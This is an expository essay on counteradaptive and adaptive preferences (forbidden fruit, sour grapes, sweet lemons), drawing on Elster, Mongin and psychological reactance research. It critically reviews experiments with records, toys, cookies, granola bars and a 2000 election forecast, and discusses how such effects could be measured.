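# Counteradaptive preferences, forbidden fruit and sweet lemons

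## How a preference can change when an option is out of reach

Counteradaptive preferences shift away from what a person can have. For example, a teenager may want to read a novel more because the school has banned it. Adaptive preferences, which are better known, do the opposite and shift towards what is available because it is available. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) made "adaptive preference" the standard term and discussed counteradaptive preferences alongside it. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have since taken up the subject.

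In the usual account of choice, people choose the option they rank highest from the feasible set, meaning the options they can actually have. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a critical essay on Elster, points out that this account gives definite results only if either the feasible set or people's preferences stay fairly stable. Economists who study demand, for example, work out how purchases change when what consumers can afford changes, assuming that their tastes stay the same. That inference fails if tastes change whenever the feasible set does.

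The standard illustration is La Fontaine's fable of a fox, nearly dead of hunger, who sees red and apparently ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. Elster opens his book's third chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 in its online edition), with these verses and draws a puzzle from them. A utilitarian who counts only the satisfaction of wants sees no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he thinks are sour, but the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will not get them.

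The fable doesn't quite fit the idea of an adaptive preference. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, notes that the grapes are not sour, so the fox is wrong about them. If the fox had instead stopped wanting them, or even come to want not to eat them, he would have made no mistake. This second fox has an adaptive preference in the strict sense, because his desire has changed rather than his beliefs about grapes. In real people the two kinds of change are hard to distinguish. Someone who says that the job she didn't get would have been dreary may have changed her mind about the job or about what she wants from a job, and we can't tell which from what she says.

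A restriction is any refusal, ban, withdrawal or access condition that removes an option from the feasible set or threatens to. The barred option is the one it puts out of reach. Sour grapes means valuing a barred option less because it is barred, and forbidden fruit means valuing it more for the same reason. Sweet lemons means valuing an option more because one is stuck with it, as when a shopper who wanted oranges gets lemons and comes to find them rather pleasant. Psychologists often mention sour grapes and sweet lemons together, as in the title of Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*.

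It is easy to take the lemons for the fox's opposite, because the fox's valuation goes down and the shopper's goes up. In Elster's sense they run the same way. Adaptive change, as Mongin puts the distinction, brings the desirable closer to the possible, and counteradaptive change pushes them further apart. The fox closes the gap by thinking less of what he can't have; the shopper closes it by thinking more of what she has. Only forbidden fruit widens it, so of the three reactions only forbidden fruit is counteradaptive. (The gap would also widen if a person went off the thing that he was left with, a possibility worth keeping in mind when it comes to measurement.)

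These definitions require that the preference change because the option is out of reach. A child who hears that the pond is off limits may want to swim there less because she infers that it is deep. She has learned something about the pond, and telling her the depth without forbidding anything would have had the same effect. Habit can also change a preference in a similar way without any restriction. Even habit and learning are hard to tell apart from the outside. Mongin asks whether a farmer who has worked in the city and returns, nostalgic, to the countryside is an addict or a well-informed man.

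Elster also distinguishes the fox from people who reshape their desires on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. He calls this character planning and thinks it differs from the fox's case both psychologically and ethically, since only the planner has a desire about which desires to have. In precommitment, a person restricts his options without changing his preferences, as Ulysses does when he asks his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely. A single case can combine all three. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front has cut off his own retreat, like Ulysses, and may find afterwards that his fear fades to suit his situation, like the fox. If he asked for the posting in the hope of becoming braver, he was also planning his character.

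### Elster's opposite pairs

Sour grapes and forbidden fruit are both proverbial, but Elster (2007) argues in *Explaining Social Behavior* that we often can't tell beforehand which to expect. His argument relies on a narrower notion of mechanism than the everyday one. He defines a mechanism as a common and easily recognised causal pattern for which we generally don't know the triggers, or can't predict the overall consequences.

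Elster's favourite evidence is proverbs, because so many of them come in contradictory pairs. Examples are "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind", "like attracts like" and "opposites attract", and "forbidden fruit tastes best" and "the grapes beyond our reach are sour". The proverbs in each pair would refute each other if they were general laws, but both can be true if they describe mechanisms that affect some people some of the time. Elster claims that at most one of the two mechanisms will operate in a given case. He stresses "at most" because some people's desires do not respond to their opportunities in either direction.

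Elster's clearest example is the children of alcoholics, some of whom drink heavily while others never touch alcohol. Copying one's parents is a common pattern, and so is doing the opposite. Nobody can predict which way a particular child will go, but once the child has become a drinker or a teetotaller, Elster thinks we may suspect we know why. He anticipates the objection that this explains nothing until somebody shows why the child took one path rather than the other. He agrees that such an account would be better, but thinks that placing a case under a general causal pattern already removes some of the mystery.

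That reply is fair as far as it goes, though it has a cost that Elster's phrasing rather hides. Take a restriction and a person's attitude to the barred option. The attitude can fall, rise or stay the same. Sour grapes covers the fall, forbidden fruit covers the rise, and "at most one" covers the case where nothing happens. A theory that fits all three outcomes has ruled out none of them, so the label "sour grapes", which anyone can stick on after the event, carries no information unless there is separate evidence that the restriction did the work. Elster's own standards demand that evidence. Earlier in the same chapter he insists that a good explanation traces the causal chain from cause to effect instead of resting on a correlation. For the fox, that might mean checking whether he had any other reason to go off grapes, or lowering the trellis to see whether his appetite comes back. (If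 it didn't, that would not clear the restriction, since some changes of preference are irreversible.)

Opposite reactions to losing an option can cancel out in a group average. Suppose a shop withdraws a product and ten customers rate it before and after. Five lower their rating by two points and five raise it by two. The average does not change, so a researcher who looks only at the average will report that customers were indifferent to the withdrawal, even though it affected every one of them. Elster makes this point about the children of alcoholics and about voters, some of whom rally to the leader in the polls while others rally to the underdog.

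In a related example from the same chapter, parents hide a drum from a small boy. This makes it harder for him to play the drum, but it may also provoke what psychologists call reactance, a motivation to recover a freedom that one feels is under threat. The two effects oppose each other and occur together, and Elster says that in general we cannot tell which will be stronger. The example doesn't break the rule that at most one of a pair occurs, because the pair of proverbs concerns what the boy wants, while these effects change what he does. He may want the drum far more than before and still play it less because he can't find it. So how much people consume of something forbidden is a poor guide to how much they want it, at least while the ban is effective.

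Elster says we cannot predict whether people will want an unavailable option more or less, but he does not claim that the outcome is objectively indeterminate. We don't know what triggers each reaction, and when someone identifies the conditions, he says, a law replaces the mechanism, though usually a weak one. His example, adapted from an ancient maxim by Publilius Syrus about loans, is that a small gift creates an obligation and a large one creates an enemy. He also reports an experiment in which it was predictable whether people would show the sour grapes or the forbidden fruit reaction. People ranked four records and expected to receive one of them the next day, but the record they had ranked third was then unavailable. Those who had expected to choose for themselves now ranked it higher, while those who had expected a random pick ranked it lower.

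The economic model in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints* suggests another possible trigger. In it, people put weights on several goals, and the weights adjust as some goals become harder to reach than others. Whether a person shows sour grapes or the opposite, "overcompensating" reaction depends on how easily other goals can substitute for the one that has become difficult. If two goals are close enough substitutes, the harder one ends up with no weight at all. This seems intuitive, since it is easier to give up on one pleasant seaside town when there is another down the coast than to give up on being healthy. But this is a result about a model, and it would take evidence to show whether people's weights actually behave this way. The trigger also differs from the one in the record experiment, which was whether people had expected to choose, though the two explanations could both be right.

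### Where a person is and what a person can have

Elster's example of a counteradaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* is a man who prefers Paris when he is in London and London when he is in Paris. Mongin argues against the apparent symmetry between this man, who disparages what he has, and the fox, who disparages what he doesn't have.

The grapes are beyond the fox's reach, and on the most plausible reading of the fable his opinion of them depends on that. His opinion could also be read as depending on a mere fact about the world, the height at which the grapes hang, but Mongin rejects this reading and notes that Elster does too. The traveller can always go from London to Paris or from Paris to London, so his feasible set is the same in both cities. His preference therefore changes in response to where he is, not to an option being out of reach. Mongin suspects that the example misled Elster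 because being in Paris looks so much like being able to stay only in Paris.

Let *F* be a person's feasible set and *s* the person's state, and let the person's ranking of all the outcomes depend on both. The fox's ranking changes when *F* changes and *s* stays the same, while the traveller's changes when *s* changes and *F* stays the same. Either kind of change can move the person's desires closer to their situation or further from it, so there are two independent distinctions, and crossing them gives four cells. Mongin complains that Elster brought in the distinction between states and feasible sets only late, to tidy things up, when he should have crossed the two distinctions from the start.

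| | Depends on the person's state | Depends on the feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive** | A man free to travel prefers London while in London and Paris while in Paris | The fox and the grapes; sweet lemons |
| **Counteradaptive** | Elster's traveller, who prefers Paris while in London and London while in Paris | The grass that is greener on the other side of the fence; forbidden fruit |

Mongin places the true counterpart of the fox in the bottom right-hand cell. His example is another saying that Elster quotes, that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence. The saying fits that cell only if the fence keeps the cow out. If the cow could cross, it would just prefer whichever field it is not in, which is the traveller's complaint again. People use the proverb in both ways, so it is a less clear example than Mongin would like. The teenager with the banned novel is a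 clearer one, because she hasn't gone anywhere and nothing about her has changed except what she is allowed to read.

Closing the border while the traveller is in London would separate the two columns. If he wanted Paris just as much the day before, his preference depends only on his state. If he wants Paris more after the closure, only the increase is forbidden fruit. The same test applies to any claim that a ban made people want something. Many people want what they lack even without a ban, so researchers have to compare people who lack the thing but could get it with people who lack it and can't.

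Sweet lemons need the same care and are, if anything, harder to identify, because a person who is stuck with an option usually also has it, so state and feasible set change together. Suppose an office hands out chairs and everybody grows fond of the one they got. They may like their chairs because they cannot swap them, which is sweet lemons as defined above. Or they may like them because the chairs are theirs, and would like them as much if they could swap, which would put them in the top left-hand cell with the man who is content wherever he is. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to allow half the office to swap and compare how much each half likes their chairs.

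Mongin raises another difficulty, which affects everything in the right-hand column. To say that the fox values the grapes less than before, we must assume that he still has preferences about grapes he knows he cannot eat. This is harmless for grapes, since shoppers can compare baskets of goods they could never afford, and standard consumer theory defines their preferences over all such baskets. But Mongin doubts how far the case generalises. In discussing what the industrial revolution did to people's preferences, Elster assumes that people can rank the society before industry, the industrial society they got, and a fairer industrial society that nobody has ever lived in. Comparing preferences before and after requires an even stronger assumption, that the earlier people had a ranking that included factories they had never heard of. Mongin allows that Elster may be right about the fairer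 society, but he finds no general guidance on when a bare possibility is definite enough for people to rank it.

Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, finds a related problem in formal logic. Several logical theories of preference change fail to give a firm analysis of sour grapes, although it looks like an obvious application for them. Hill connects the difficulty with relating decisions that people make in different situations. This is less of a concern for small, concrete options. If a shop refuses to sell someone a particular coat, she still knows well enough what the coat is like, and can say today and next week how much she would like to have it.

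### Telling a rise from a fall

Elster thinks that blind adaptation, like the fox's, typically lowers the value of what is out of reach, while deliberate character planning tends to raise the value of what is within reach. If he is right, knowing which value changed would give a clue to whether a person had drifted into contentment or worked at it. Mongin accepts that the observation may be accurate but objects that ordinary utility theory has trouble expressing it, because the theory has no absolute zero.

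Economists represent how a person ranks options by assigning each option a number, called a utility. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters. In richer versions, the relative sizes of the gaps between them also matter, as on the Celsius scale. In both versions the zero point is a convention, as it is for Celsius, so adding two to every number leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Within such a theory, "the barred option went down" and "everything else went up" therefore describe the same change.

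An example with three options shows the problem and suggests a remedy. Suppose a woman rates three holiday cottages from 0 to 10, giving A a 6, C a 5.5 and B a 5. The agency then tells her that A is no longer available and that she will have B. It neither offers nor refuses her C, which is there only for comparison. Afterwards she rates all three again. The table shows her new ratings for each of several things that might have happened in her mind.

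| What happened | A (barred) | B (assigned) | C (comparison) | A minus B | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +1 | A, C, B |
| Sour grapes | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | −1 | C, B, A |
| Sweet lemons | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | −1 | B, A, C |
| Half of each | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −1 | B, C, A |
| Forbidden fruit | 8 | 5 | 5.5 | +3 | A, C, B |

In each of the three adaptive rows, A starts one point ahead of B and finishes one point behind. The woman now prefers the cottage she is getting to the one she lost, by the same margin every time, so without the column for C we can't tell whether A fell, B rose or both. Ratings of 4 and 5 differ from ratings of 6 and 7 only by a constant, and that difference is meaningless in a theory without a zero. The printed rating scale does have a zero, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a disappointed person may start rating everything lower. A lower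 number for A then needn't mean that A has fallen relative to any other option.

Comparing A and B with a third cottage, C, shows which of them the woman has changed her mind about. She first ranked A above C and C above B, and she now prefers B to A. If she only likes A less, C is now at the top. If she only likes B more, C is at the bottom. If both have changed, C can stay in the middle. C serves as a fixed point in place of the missing zero, so the comparison doesn't require agreement about what a rating of 5 means.

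This method cannot detect forbidden fruit here. A rises from 6 to 8, but the order stays A, C, B because A was already her favourite. The wider gap between A and B shows that something has changed only if the researcher trusts the sizes of her ratings. Even then, the gap would be the same if A had stayed at 6 and B had fallen to 3, so the researcher must compare both with C to tell whether she has come to long for the lost cottage or to resent the one she got. A study that collects only rankings and bars people's first choice can therefore detect adaptive changes but not counteradaptive ones. One solution is to include an option that the person initially likes better than A, such as a cottage D rated 7, which A would overtake by rising to 8. In the record experiment that Elster describes, the missing record was the one that people had ranked third out of four, so it could move up or down.

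This reasoning assumes that the woman's opinion of C hasn't changed, which the ratings cannot confirm. Suppose that A and C are by the sea and B is inland. When she loses A, she consoles herself by thinking that seaside cottages are damp. This is sour grapes, but it lowers her rating of C as well as A. A falls to 4, C falls to 3.5, and B stays at 5. The order is now B, A, C, with the same gaps that sweet lemons would have produced, so anyone reading the table would conclude that she had grown fond of B. A comparison item is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking that the restriction didn't affect its rating, so it is better to choose one that doesn't much resemble the barred option.

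## Experiments on options that are threatened or removed

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm published a theory of how people respond when they lose an option or are about to lose one. He assumed that people value the freedom to do particular things as well as the things themselves. He called their response when somebody interferes with such a freedom "reactance".

In *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of the research since then, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) break the theory into four steps. First, a person believes she is free to do something, which requires knowing about the option and feeling capable of taking it. Second, something threatens or eliminates that freedom. Third, this arouses reactance, and fourth, she tries to restore the freedom. Someone who has never heard of a film therefore can't feel reactance when the cinema drops it, however much she would have enjoyed it.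 Even something pleasant, such as a favour, can be a threat, and people sometimes resist returning one because they feel pressed to.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell an example of Brehm's in which a man is told to do what he already wanted to do. Mr Smith often plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday Mrs Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He now wants to play golf much less than he otherwise would, and he would rather be in the workshop. An order to do one thing implicitly forbids the alternatives, so Mrs Smith has ruled out the workshop without mentioning it.

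Forbidden fruit, or wanting the barred option more, is only one possible effect of reactance. Fukada (1998) reports in *Psychological reactance theory (3)* that Brehm expected people to want the threatened behaviour more and to feel more able to do it. He also expected them to do it, to do other things that imply they could, and to encourage people like themselves to do it. A later version of the theory added hostility towards the source of the threat and denial that the threat exists. A teenager whose school has banned a novel might long for it, but might also read it under the desk, read some other unsuitable book, lend the novel to a friend or become hostile to the headteacher.

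Fukada reports that people are more likely to defy a restriction openly when they expect to succeed, when defiance would have only minor consequences for them and when the restriction seems illegitimate. If the consequences would outweigh their reactance, they may not visibly respond. The only sign that the restriction affected them is then a change in how attractive they find the option, so it makes sense to ask them about that.

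### What is supposed to make reactance stronger

Brehm expected stronger reactance when the freedom matters more to the person. Fukada applies this to opinions. Someone strongly convinced of a view cares a great deal about being free to hold it and hardly at all about being free to reject it, so pressure to drop the view should arouse strong reactance and pressure to keep it should arouse none. A person with a moderate conviction should resist pressure in both directions, though less when the pressure is toward the view she already holds.

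The theory also predicts more reactance when a restriction takes away a larger share of a person's freedoms, so losing two records out of four should provoke more than losing two out of forty. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one early study that supports this prediction and a later one that did not, and they found little research since. They also found little research on Brehm's claim that people react more strongly when nothing else would meet the same need. That claim is consistent with the economic model in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints*, in which people give up more easily on goals that have close substitutes.

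Severe threats produce more reactance than mild ones, and people resist a message more when they notice that it is meant to persuade them. Fitzsimons and Lehmann add that a restriction aimed at someone personally, such as an order from a superior, arouses more reactance than a shop running out of a flavour of ice cream. *Promotion Reactance* (Kivetz, 2005) cites earlier research in which a threat with implications for future freedoms had a greater effect than an isolated one.

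According to Brehm, reactance ends when people become convinced that they cannot recover a freedom. They stop believing that they have it, and they lose their extra desire for the barred option.

### A missing record and a forbidden toy

Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966) reported the classic test, the record experiment that Elster describes, in *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*. People who had expected to choose ranked the missing record higher than before, while those who had expected a random pick ranked it lower.

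The comparison with the random group makes this design persuasive. Everyone learned that the same record was missing, so it was equally scarce for both groups. But only the people who had expected to choose lost a freedom, so neither scarcity nor disappointment alone can explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. Perhaps expecting to choose made people think harder about the records, but it isn't obvious why that would favour the one they had ranked third.

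Other researchers also used records. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports two experiments with 96 German pupils aged 15 to 17, who could choose one of four records as a present until two became unavailable. As the title indicates, the effects could outlast the restriction. Lifting a ban to see whether a desire fades is therefore an unreliable test of whether the ban caused it.

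In children, the direction of the change seems to depend on age. Intropsych's *Psychological Reactance*, a teaching text, describes an experiment by Allen and Allen (1974) in which children ranked five toys twice, about three minutes apart, and were forbidden one of them in between. Preschoolers ranked the forbidden toy lower the second time, and fourth graders, who are nine or ten years old, ranked it higher. Averaging over both ages might have shown no effect. The preschoolers' reaction looks like sour grapes, but it could also be learning, since a small child may reasonably suppose that something is wrong with a toy an adult forbids. Sex may matter as well. In Sharon Brehm's 1981 experiment, boys wanted what they could not obtain, as the theory predicts, but losing the choice had no overall effect on girls.

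In the early experiments on authority, only the experimenter took the choice away. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Reactance Theory*, objected that nobody could generalise from these experiments to social issues, and instead studied a real government ban on phosphates.

### Scarce cookies

Restrictions often make something scarce without removing it. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, studied such scarcity with chocolate chip cookies. They recruited 146 female psychology students at the University of North Carolina and discarded the data of 12 who refused to eat a cookie or became suspicious.

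Each student sat in front of a jar that held either two cookies or ten. A second experimenter then came in. For some students, he swapped the jar for his own, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He said either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident or that his participants had eaten more cookies than he expected (or fewer, when he brought ten). For the other students, he only checked the supply and left. The first experimenter also told each student that either many or only a few people had yet to take part. The student then tasted a cookie and rated it.

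The table gives the average answers to two of the questions. Students rated their wish to eat more from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all), so a lower number means a stronger desire. The first figure in each cell is for students who heard that many people were still to come, and the second is for those who heard that few were.

| Cookies in the jar | Wish to eat more | Fair price per pound (cents) |
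|---|---|---|
| Ten, then two, because others ate so many | 2.25 / 3.00 | 71.5 / 60.3 |
| Ten, then two, by accident | 3.27 / 3.75 | 60.9 / 52.4 |
| Two throughout | 4.08 / 4.40 | 45.8 / 56.2 |
| Ten throughout | 5.64 / 5.46 | 46.2 / 45.8 |
| Two, then ten, by accident | 6.30 / 6.64 | 45.9 / 46.4 |
| Two, then ten, because others ate so few | 7.17 / 6.82 | 37.5 / 37.5 |

Students wanted the cookies more when there were two throughout than when there were ten. They wanted them even more when the number had dropped from ten to two, especially if it dropped because of demand from other people. The published test statistic implies a difference in desire of about 1.1 standard deviations between a constant two and a constant ten (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average). That is a large effect, but the estimate is rough because each group had only about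 twenty students.

Two results were unexpected. The researchers had predicted that the cookies would seem more valuable if many people were still waiting to take part. But when the jar held two cookies throughout, the number of people waiting made no difference to how much the students wanted them, and they suggested a higher price when few people were waiting. Also, although the students wanted more of the scarce cookies, none of the conditions affected how good they said the cookies tasted.

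Reactance may not explain much of this. The students who saw two cookies throughout had lost nothing, yet they wanted more than those who saw ten. The bottom half of the table is even harder for the theory to explain. Students whose supply rose from two to ten liked the cookies less than students who had ten all along, although nobody had interfered with their freedom. A contrast effect would explain both halves, because two cookies seem few after ten and ten seem many after two. Worchel and colleagues suggest that contrast may explain why a drop in supply had more effect than constant scarcity. They still attribute some of their results to reactance, and they may be right, but either could explain the effect of a simple fall in supply.

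### Quality, curiosity and attention

Scarcity can also be evidence of quality. If other students ate the cookies unexpectedly fast, the cookies are probably good. Worchel and colleagues propose this kind of bandwagon reasoning to explain why scarcity caused by high demand had more effect than scarcity caused by an accident. A student who reasons this way has learned something about the cookies, just as the child in the earlier example learns from a ban that the pond is deep, so the extra desire isn't a case of forbidden fruit.

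An accidental swap gave students no information about quality, yet those who lost cookies this way still wanted more than students who had two throughout, by 0.81 points in one comparison and 0.65 in the other (second row of the table). The researchers tested the accident and demand conditions together against constant scarcity, so it is uncertain whether the accident condition alone would have differed significantly. The taste ratings are also puzzling if the students were judging quality. If they ignored other people's appetites when rating the taste because they had just eaten a cookie and could judge for themselves, those appetites should not have affected their desire for more cookies either.

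Curiosity is a more serious alternative explanation when people don't know what the barred option is like. A pupil may want to read a banned novel to find out what the fuss is about, and would lose interest after a dull first chapter. The cookie experiment largely avoids this problem because every student tasted a cookie before rating it. Letting people try an option before restricting it should remove most of the effect if curiosity causes it, but leave it intact if reactance does.

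A restriction may also make people notice an option that they would otherwise have ignored. To control for this, Worchel and colleagues had the second experimenter come in and ask about the cookies even when he wasn't going to change anything. The control is imperfect, because taking someone's jar away draws more attention to it than glancing at it does. The record experiment controls for attention better, because the same record was missing for people in both groups and only some of them came to want it more.

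### Unwelcome advice and empty shelves

Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied a much weaker kind of pressure. They gave 130 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of four possible granola bars. Bar C, with a taste score of 9 out of 10 and 220 calories, was better in both respects than bar B, which scored 8 and had 365 calories. Bar A scored 7.5 and had 125 calories, and bar D was worse than A in both respects. After forming an impression, each student read a recommendation for or against either B or C, either from the magazine *Health and Fitness* or from somebody at a taste test in a shopping mall. The students then said which bar they would choose and how they would make up a selection of three.

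The stranger in the mall made no significant difference. When the advice came from the magazine, the students tended to do the opposite.

| The magazine's advice | Number of C bars in a selection of three | Chose C | Satisfaction with the decision (1–10) | Difficulty (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for C | 2.12 | 70.6% | 8.78 | 3.41 |
| Strongly against C | 2.71 | 92.9% | 4.74 | 7.79 |
| Strongly for B | 2.31 | 86.7% | 6.19 | 6.50 |
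| Strongly against B | 1.71 | 70.6% | 8.10 | 3.00 |

Students who read that they should avoid the attractive bar picked more of it than students who read that they should take it, and they were much less happy with their decision. Each group had only about sixteen people, and everyone received a recommendation, so there was no comparison with people who got none.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann consider whether advice that contradicts a first impression merely makes people more involved in the choice. Hardly anyone chose B or D anyway, although looking at the figures again would certainly show that B is a poor bar. The real choice was between A and C, where one bar tastes better and the other has fewer calories, so extra care doesn't obviously favour C. Reactance seems to me the more likely explanation for the pattern, although the experiment doesn't show that anyone came to like C more. The students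 may have chosen it to assert themselves against the magazine, which could not have stopped them from having it.

A shop that runs out of a product takes an option away. Fitzsimons and Lehmann report an earlier study by Fitzsimons (2000), in which consumers' likelihood of switching to another shop on the next visit rose by 53% when the product they most preferred was out of stock, and by 24% when the missing product was the last one they would have considered. Switching after losing a favourite is partly common sense, since the other shop may have it in stock. That explanation is less convincing for a product the customer hardly wanted, so the smaller figure is arguably better evidence of resentment. Neither figure measures whether the missing product became more attractive.

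### Why would a ban add to the appeal?

Brehm's theory connects lost freedom to increased desire but explains little about the process in between. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, complain that after more than fifty years the field still has no general model of this process, and they try to build one from goal systems theory. In that theory, the mind links goals with the means of achieving them, and a stronger link makes the means seem more effective. The links share a limited total strength, so a means that serves two goals seems less effective for each than if it served only one.

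Schumpe and Leander argue that when something serves one goal and damages another, the damage strengthens its link to the goal it serves. The worse chocolate chip ice cream seems for someone's diet, the better it seems as a way to enjoy food. A teenager who wants to obey her parents may likewise find drugs at a party more tempting because taking them would break the rules. They recommend offering people another way to reach the same goal, so that the forbidden one seems less necessary.

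Unlike Brehm's theory, this account predicts that a ban adds to the appeal only for people who care about something that breaking the ban would damage. If a teenager has no wish at all to obey her parents, their rules should not make the drugs any more attractive to her. On Brehm's theory, she should feel reactance as long as she thinks of herself as free to take them. An experiment could test this by measuring how much people care about complying before imposing a ban.

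The account also doesn't easily explain the missing record, which didn't damage any goal that people held. The account may explain temptation better than it explains unavailability. Consistent with this reading, a pilot study by Schumpe found that pointing out the bad consequences of a harmful behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to engage in it and highly committed people more willing, but the study tested warnings, not bans. Schumpe and Leander also suggest that Romeo and Juliet might soon have tired of each other if their families had not interfered, but this is only an illustration and not evidence that parental opposition strengthens love.

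### Measuring reactance

Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly. Early researchers inferred it from defiance or from people rating what they had lost as more attractive. This makes the theory hard to test, because the same higher rating is both the evidence for reactance and the effect that reactance is supposed to explain.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2005 proposal by Dillard and Shen to treat reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, such as arguments against a message the person has just read. Communication researchers have largely adopted this approach. In a typical experiment, some people read a message full of words like "must" and "should", while others read a version with "perhaps" and "maybe". The researchers then compare how angry the two groups are and how much they argue against the message. Other researchers have measured heart rate,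 which responds immediately when people's own freedom is threatened, but only after a delay when they see someone else's freedom threatened.

However, anger and counterarguments differ from desire. A leaflet about drinking can make a man furious without making him want a drink any more than before. Schumpe and Leander note that researchers have questioned whether reactance is a motivation at all because of these measures.

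Some questionnaires treat reactance as a lasting trait. The best known, by Hong and Page, has 14 items, including "I find contradicting others stimulating". Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only in people who scored higher on the trait. They also cite critics who suspect that such scales only measure how emotional people are.

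Kivetz used a shortened version of this scale in a study of loyalty programmes, with 81 travellers at a train station. Some considered a programme that required buying ten books, others considered one that required buying ten music CDs, and all chose between a free book and a free CD as the reward. People tended to pick the reward that matched what they had to buy. Among those who scored high on the scale, changing the required purchase shifted the choice of reward by 67 percentage points, compared with 24 among low scorers. In a second problem, with groceries and petrol, the shifts were 81 points for high scorers and 58 for low scorers, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

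Kivetz argues that a person who earns a free book by buying books can tell herself that she simply likes books and that nobody is steering her. If he is right, people can protect their sense of freedom by reinterpreting what they do, without coming to want anything out of reach, and researchers who looked only for forbidden fruit would miss this.

### How large the effects are

The newest meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026), combines the results of 33 studies from 28 articles published between 2005 and 2024. Wording that threatens people's freedom increased anger (*r* = 0.21), negative thoughts (*r* = 0.17) and reactance overall (*r* = 0.20) compared with milder wording. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A value of 0.20 means that the wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's reactance, a small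 but not negligible effect. Whether a message stressed the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting made no significant difference.

Li and Shi also found that readers who were angrier (*r* = −0.23) or had more negative thoughts (*r* = −0.18) were less persuaded. If forceful wording affected persuasion only through anger, multiplying its effect on anger (0.21) by −0.23 would give an overall effect of about −0.05. This rough estimate assumes a simple causal chain, but it shows that forceful wording may affect persuasion much less than it affects anger.

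In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined 35 studies on health messages, with 10,658 participants, and reached broadly similar conclusions. The results varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and sex. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, a news report on this meta-analysis, Petrova (2026) describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but fairly weak. She also reports that messages with more threatening features, such as imperatives and exclamation marks, did not produce stronger reactions than messages with fewer.

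These figures come from studies of messages, most of which left people free to ignore the advice, so none of them, including *r* = 0.20, measures how much more people like something they can't have. The much larger gap in the cookie experiment is closer to such a measure, but it comes from one small study and doesn't separate any reactance from contrast.

Showing that a persuasive message backfires requires a comparison with people who received no message. A person who reads "you must floss" may floss less than someone who reads "consider flossing" but still more than someone who reads nothing. Hong Kong Baptist University said in *Ditch the directives*, a news release about Li and Shi's work, that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what the message requests, but the correlations don't establish that. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) conclude in *Climate Change Consensus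 Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change may arouse reactance in conservatives, but they found no meta-analytic evidence that it backfires.

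## Experiments on liking what one is stuck with

A nurse moves to the night shift because her hospital has closed its day clinic, and six months later she says she likes working nights. This could be sweet lemons, but learning or habit could also explain it. If she chose nights over weekends herself, she may also be defending her decision, since people tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it.

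A clean test would let chance decide who may swap, like the test suggested for the office chairs, so that learning, habit and choice affect both groups alike. Researchers have often used weaker methods. One is to ask people how likely an event is and how much they want it. In the American presidential election of 1980, for example, expecting a candidate to win correlated at 0.51 with preferring him. But as Kay and colleagues point out, such a correlation could equally come from wishful thinking, where people expect what they already want. Another method is to compare voters' attitudes before and after an election, but by the second measurement the voters have read the newspapers and seen the result, so they may have learned something about the winner.

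### A forecast before an election

Kay and colleagues tried to vary only how likely an outcome seemed. In the week before the presidential election of November 2000, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each person read a forecast from experts who were said to have predicted the last four presidential elections to within one per cent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a win for Al Gore by 51% to 43%, through a tie at 47%, to a win for George W. Bush by 51% to 43%. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would each be for them.

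| Respondents | Rating of Bush as his victory looked likelier | Rating of Gore as his victory looked likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans (83) | Rose (*p* < .001) | Rose (*p* < .001) |
| Democrats (115) | Rose modestly (*p* = .07) | Rose (*p* < .05) |
| Nonpartisans (88) | No significant trend | No significant trend |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if the forecast made no difference, and researchers usually want it below .05.

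Kay and colleagues call it sweet lemons when people like the opposing candidate more as he becomes more likely to win, and sour grapes when they like their own candidate less as he becomes less likely to win. By these definitions, the Republicans clearly showed both effects. The Democrats showed sour grapes about Gore but only weak signs of sweet lemons about Bush.

The sweet-lemons half of the result is more informative. Elster and the economist George Loewenstein had proposed that people savour good events that are likely and dread bad ones that are likely. Savouring would also make a Republican rate a Bush presidency higher as it became more likely, so her ratings of Bush don't show whether she was disparaging a presidency she might not get or savouring one she might. Comparisons with the tied forecast could have helped show whether her ratings fell when Bush was likely to lose or rose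 when he was likely to win, but the published tests only checked for a straight-line trend across all five versions. If she dreaded a Gore victory, a forecast that he would win should have made it seem worse to her, but it seemed better.

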